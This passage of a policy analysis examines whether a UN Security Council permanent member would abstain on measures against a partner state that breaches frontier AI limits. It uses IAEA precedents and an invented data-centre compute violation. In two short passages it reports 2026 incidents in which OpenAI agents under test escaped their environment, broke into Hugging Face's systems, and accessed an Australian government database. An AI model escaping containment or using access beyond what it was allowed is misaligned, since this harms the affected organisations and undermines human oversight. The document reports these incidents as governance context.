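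Votes in favour have not guaranteed compliance either. Russia voted for every UN sanctions resolution on North Korea from 2006 to 2017, but once its needs changed, it breached the arms embargo by obtaining North Korean missiles and shells for its war in Ukraine. An abstention may be a sign that a state will enforce a measure reluctantly, but the state's current interest in the target is probably a better guide to whether it will comply. Evidence that abstaining members comply is harder to collect than evidence of breaches, because UN experts report the weapons that arrive and not the shipments that a government quietly refused.

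Other states can do some of the monitoring themselves. After Russia ended the North Korea panel, the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up a team to report on violations. France said after the September 2026 vetoes that it would study how to enforce the sanctions on Iran, and Associated Press said one possibility was a similar team with Britain, Germany and the United States. Such a team could publish its findings and help its members act against companies in their own countries. But it would have no authority from the Council, and China and Russia would have no duty to answer its questions.

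## Whether a permanent member would abstain on AI measures against a partner

The Security Council has held formal meetings on artificial intelligence since 2023, but it has never adopted a resolution on frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time. No permanent member has therefore had to choose between a partner state and a Council measure on AI. No published work appears to apply the argument for strategic abstention to AI, so any prediction has to rely on votes on other subjects and on what governments have said about AI.

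### What the Council has done on AI

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. At the second meeting, Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

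At a high-level debate organised by South Korea on 24 September 2025, the American representative rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center noted that the United States had taken a different tone as host less than a year earlier. Russia still argued that the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere, such as the talks on autonomous weapons.

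The briefing of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. It followed a summer of incidents, including one in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI company. Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The heads of both companies briefed the Council, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

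France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that this reasoning would bring AI within the Council's remit. This matters because Article 39 of the Charter requires the Council to find at least a threat to the peace before it can take a Chapter VII measure.

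The United States disagreed with France. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had said that the United States would reject efforts to control AI (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards.

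China was more open to a UN role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked states to cooperate and to give development and security equal weight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy representative said states should decide on controls at the national level and any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. If enforcement also required consensus, any government could block action against itself.

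None of these statements was about sanctions. Britain and France asked for rules and standards, and a government can want those without wanting the Council to punish breaches. The American and Russian objections are more informative, because a government that opposes international rules on AI will probably also oppose enforcing them.

The Council has since moved a little further. On 18 November 2026 its members held the first meeting of an informal expert group on how technology affects peace and security, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Six days later Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks and a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

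The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that a dedicated Council body on AI would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists. It also says that the Council has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat under Article 39, and that the Council's existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. Permanent members that cannot agree on such a body are unlikely to propose sanctions together, but a member can abstain on a measure it disagrees with if it is willing to tolerate it.

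### The US–China channel and the Assembly committee's vote

China and the United States have cooperated more on AI directly with each other than through the Council. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

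Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in November that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents. He also said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

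The arrangement is evidence that both governments see some AI accidents as a shared danger, but it doesn't commit either of them to act against anyone, let alone a partner. Still, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that the talks continued while Trump publicly rejected guardrails, so a government's speeches about global governance may not reliably predict how it would vote in an emergency.

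States were also divided over AI in the General Assembly. In late November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) attributes these figures to the UN, but Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported 42 abstentions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and Britain said it lacked consensus. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural.

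The committee was not voting on enforcement, and some states probably opposed the text because of its sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea. Still, the result suggests that even a text without penalties can divide states when its author is a permanent member on one side of the usual disputes. Sponsors of a Council measure would do better to let the states harmed by an incident introduce it.

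### How a breach could reach the Council

At the September briefing, Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to verify commitments, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and notification of serious incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) includes no proposal for dealing with a state that broke such an agreement.

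The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for filling that gap. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. The IAEA's statute provides for referral to the Council, which they did not discuss.

A state under IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. No state has a veto on the board, but the veto applies as usual when the Council then makes its own decision.

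Permanent members have responded very differently to these referrals. The board reported North Korea in April 1993. The next month the Council adopted resolution 825, which called on North Korea to honour its safeguards obligations but contained no sanctions, by 13 votes to none with two abstentions. China abstained, although North Korea was its ally. In June 2011 the board reported Syria over a suspected reactor, with China and Russia voting against the referral, and the Council never adopted anything on the matter.

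Iran's case went furthest. The IAEA's board decided in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, which unanimously imposed sanctions that December. Russia was building a nuclear power station for Iran at Bushehr, and the sponsors exempted equipment for reactors of that type, so Russia could vote for the sanctions without giving up its contract.

An AI agreement could copy these steps, with an inspectorate, a board that decides by majority and a duty to report breaches to the Council. Referral would make a reluctant permanent member less likely to veto, because the accusation would come from an agency that it and its partner had both accepted rather than from a rival government. But states would first have to create the agency. Its inspectors would also have a harder job than the IAEA's, who can weigh and seal nuclear material, because a company can copy a trained model quickly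 and leave little physical trace.

### An invented case: a data centre over the limit

Suppose all five permanent members and most other states have agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train one AI model unless inspectors from a new agency are present. A partner state, the host, has a data centre with 400,000 advanced chips. The agency's board reports that a company there trained a model for 90 days, went over the limit and kept the inspectors out.

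The permanent member that backs the host may have sold the chips, or it may rent the data centre's output and use the models there for research or military planning. Its interests differ in the two cases, so the table gives its likely vote for each. The tallies are guesses and assume that no other permanent member votes against.

| Draft | Patron sells the chips | Patron uses the output | Plausible tally |
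|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding mission | Abstains | Abstains | 13-0-2, adopted |
| Demand for inspection | Abstains | Abstains if its own data is protected | 12-0-3, adopted |
| Chip embargo | Votes against | Abstains | 10-1-4, vetoed, or 10-0-5, adopted |
| Asset freezes | Votes against | Votes against | 9-1-5, vetoed |
| Authorised force | Votes against | Votes against | 7-1-7, fails for lack of votes |

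The Council could send a small fact-finding team to examine the site's power records, interview staff and report within 60 days. This would do the patron little harm, and a veto would suggest it had something to hide. The patron might even vote in favour if it did not know what the host had been doing. A cautious patron could still object, as the great powers did in 1945, that an investigation may be the first step towards enforcement.

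If the Council demanded that the host admit the agency's inspectors within fourteen days and preserve its training logs, a patron that had only sold the chips would have little reason to object. A patron that used the models' output might worry that inspectors would learn what it had asked the models to do. If the sponsors limited inspection to the number of chips, the electricity used and the training logs, and excluded customers' data, the patron would probably abstain. It might add that it did not consider the demand binding, as the United States said of the Gaza ceasefire resolution in 2024.

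A chip embargo would require every UN member, including the patron, to stop supplying advanced chips to the host. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the data centre's 400,000 chips would have cost $12 billion, and a patron that sells the chips would lose any later orders. A patron that only uses the output would lose much less at first, because the installed chips would keep running. The sponsors might win over the seller by exempting spare parts, as they exempted the Bushehr type of reactor, or by giving the embargo an end date. If the seller stopped sales by itself, its competitors could lawfully take over the customer, but an embargo would prevent that.

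UN asset freezes normally block a listed company's funds and forbid anyone to make funds available to it. If the Council listed the company that runs the data centre, the chip seller could no longer collect payment from it and the user of its output could no longer pay it, so both would have a direct reason to veto the listing. They might tolerate a freeze on a few managers, much as China and Russia abstained in 2005 on sanctions against people who obstructed peace in Darfur.

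If a draft resolution authorises states to disable the data centre by force, the patron votes against it, particularly if its own engineers work there. Many elected members would probably hesitate too, since bombing a data centre in a country at peace is a much bigger step than protecting a city under attack. If only seven members vote in favour, the draft fails whatever the patron does.

### Why the patron might abstain

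In most of the earlier cases, a permanent member that abstained avoided blame but gained little from the measure itself. An AI measure might also give it some protection. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). A model that escaped from the host's data centre could attack computers in the patron's territory as easily as anyone else's.

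Friendly relations did not prevent AI incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. Australia, an American ally, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A patron that took these incidents seriously might want inspectors in its partner's data centre for its own safety, even if it disliked asking for them publicly. Unlike a veto on an ordinary arms embargo, a veto on AI measures would then leave in place a danger to the patron itself.

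This argument depends on what the patron believes about the data centre. A government that supplied the chips and has engineers on site may think it has the problem under control. One that relies on the data centre's output may accept a risk that it would not accept from a rival's. The US–China channel shows that two permanent members were worried enough to agree to exchange warnings, but that is a much smaller concession than giving up a contract or a military advantage.

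The host might also embarrass its patron, for example by hiding the training run from it or reselling some of the chips to a buyer the patron had forbidden. The patron had signed the agreement too, and may have assured other governments that the host was complying. Vetoing an inspection would associate the patron with the breach, so it might abstain to keep its distance without joining the accusers.

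A patron in that position could also tell the host privately that it would not veto the draft, and advise the host to admit the inspectors before the Council met. If the host agreed, the Council would not need to vote. The patron would have enforced the limit without a public break, and the voting record would not show its role.

Support from the host's neighbours would probably matter less than it did over Libya or Iran. An AI incident can cause its worst damage on another continent, so the states with the best claim to be heard might be outside the host's region. If they included the patron's friends or important customers, a veto would still harm the patron's relations with them.

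### Why the patron might use its veto

The hardest objection to overcome is probably the precedent that AI measures would set. Reuters describes China and the United States as the two dominant players in AI development. If the Council decided that an unusually large training run threatened the peace, the same finding could apply to the work of companies in both countries. Either country could veto sanctions against itself, but other governments could cite the finding in the General Assembly or use it to justify their own trade restrictions. An American government that opposes global governance of AI would have reason to block such a finding even if it had no wish to protect the host state.

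Sponsors could try to limit the decision to one case. In 2008, when the Council authorised states to enter Somali waters to fight pirates, it stated that the authorisation applied only to Somalia and did not create a precedent in customary law. Similar wording might satisfy a patron worried about legal precedent, but it would do less to ease worries about political precedent, because everyone would know that the Council had once acted against a training run.

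The patron could also dispute the evidence, sometimes in good faith. Suppose each of the 400,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations at full speed. But chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total would be 1.24 × 10²⁷, which is over the limit, while at 30 per cent it would be 0.93 × 10²⁷, which is under it.

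Satellite images and electricity records might show how many chips the host had and that they were switched on, but not their exact speed or whether they were training one large model, training several smaller ones or answering customers' questions. The host's logs could settle this, but the host has kept the inspectors out. Any remaining evidence might come from intelligence agencies, and many governments remember the American presentation to the Council in February 2003 on Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. A patron could reasonably refuse to support an embargo based on such evidence, but it would have a harder time giving the same reason for blocking an inspection meant to resolve the doubt.

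The other difficulty is that the Council may act too slowly. At 40 per cent of full speed, the data centre would pass the limit after about 72 days. The Council needed more than ten months to impose sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's referral, and the South Sudan embargo took four years. It went from sanctions on Libya to authorising force in less than three weeks, but Qadhafi's troops were then visibly approaching Benghazi. A training run gives no such visible warning, and the evidence is weakest in the early weeks, when stopping it would do the most good.

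A chip embargo cannot undo a finished training run, and the company may already have sent copies of the model abroad. The patron might by then find it easier to abstain, because it already has what it wanted. An abstention on sanctions would therefore be poor evidence that the Council could have stopped the run. To act in time, the Council would probably have to demand inspection within days of the agency's report, and the agreement would need to specify beforehand what evidence was sufficient.

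### What each alternative would require of the patron

Governments that did not want to depend on an abstention could try other routes. The table compares these routes only on what each would require of the patron, because the difficulty here is getting the patron to cooperate.

| Route | What the patron would have to do |
|---|---|
| Abstention | Refrain from voting against one draft |
| Charter amendment | Ratify a permanent limit on its own veto |
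| Pledge of veto restraint | Sign in advance, then keep its word when its partner is the target |
| General Assembly recommendation | Nothing for adoption, but comply voluntarily |
| Action outside the Council | Nothing if other states control the supplies, otherwise join in |

A Charter amendment would be the largest concession, because the patron would give up its veto on AI measures in every future case, including cases against itself. A pledge would be a smaller concession because it is not legally binding. Britain and France have signed a 2015 code of conduct under which states promise not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. China, Russia and the United States have not signed, and the code does not cover AI. A patron that would keep such a pledge would probably abstain without one, although having signed might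 make a veto more embarrassing.

The General Assembly can recommend an embargo without the permanent member's vote. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members voting for or against, and the Russian draft on AI received only 58 per cent in committee (79 of 136 votes). Even if adopted, a recommendation would not oblige the permanent member to stop selling chips to its partner.

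Outside the Council, states can restrict their own exports without the patron's cooperation. This could work if the patron only uses the data centre's output and other countries make the chips. If the patron makes the chips, other states can do little to stop it from selling them.

Abstention therefore requires less of the patron than any other route that would bind it. But it does not help when the violator is itself a permanent member willing to veto. The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain would not remove that veto, because the rule does not extend to Chapter VII. If the data centre in the example were in China or the United States, that country could vote against all five drafts.
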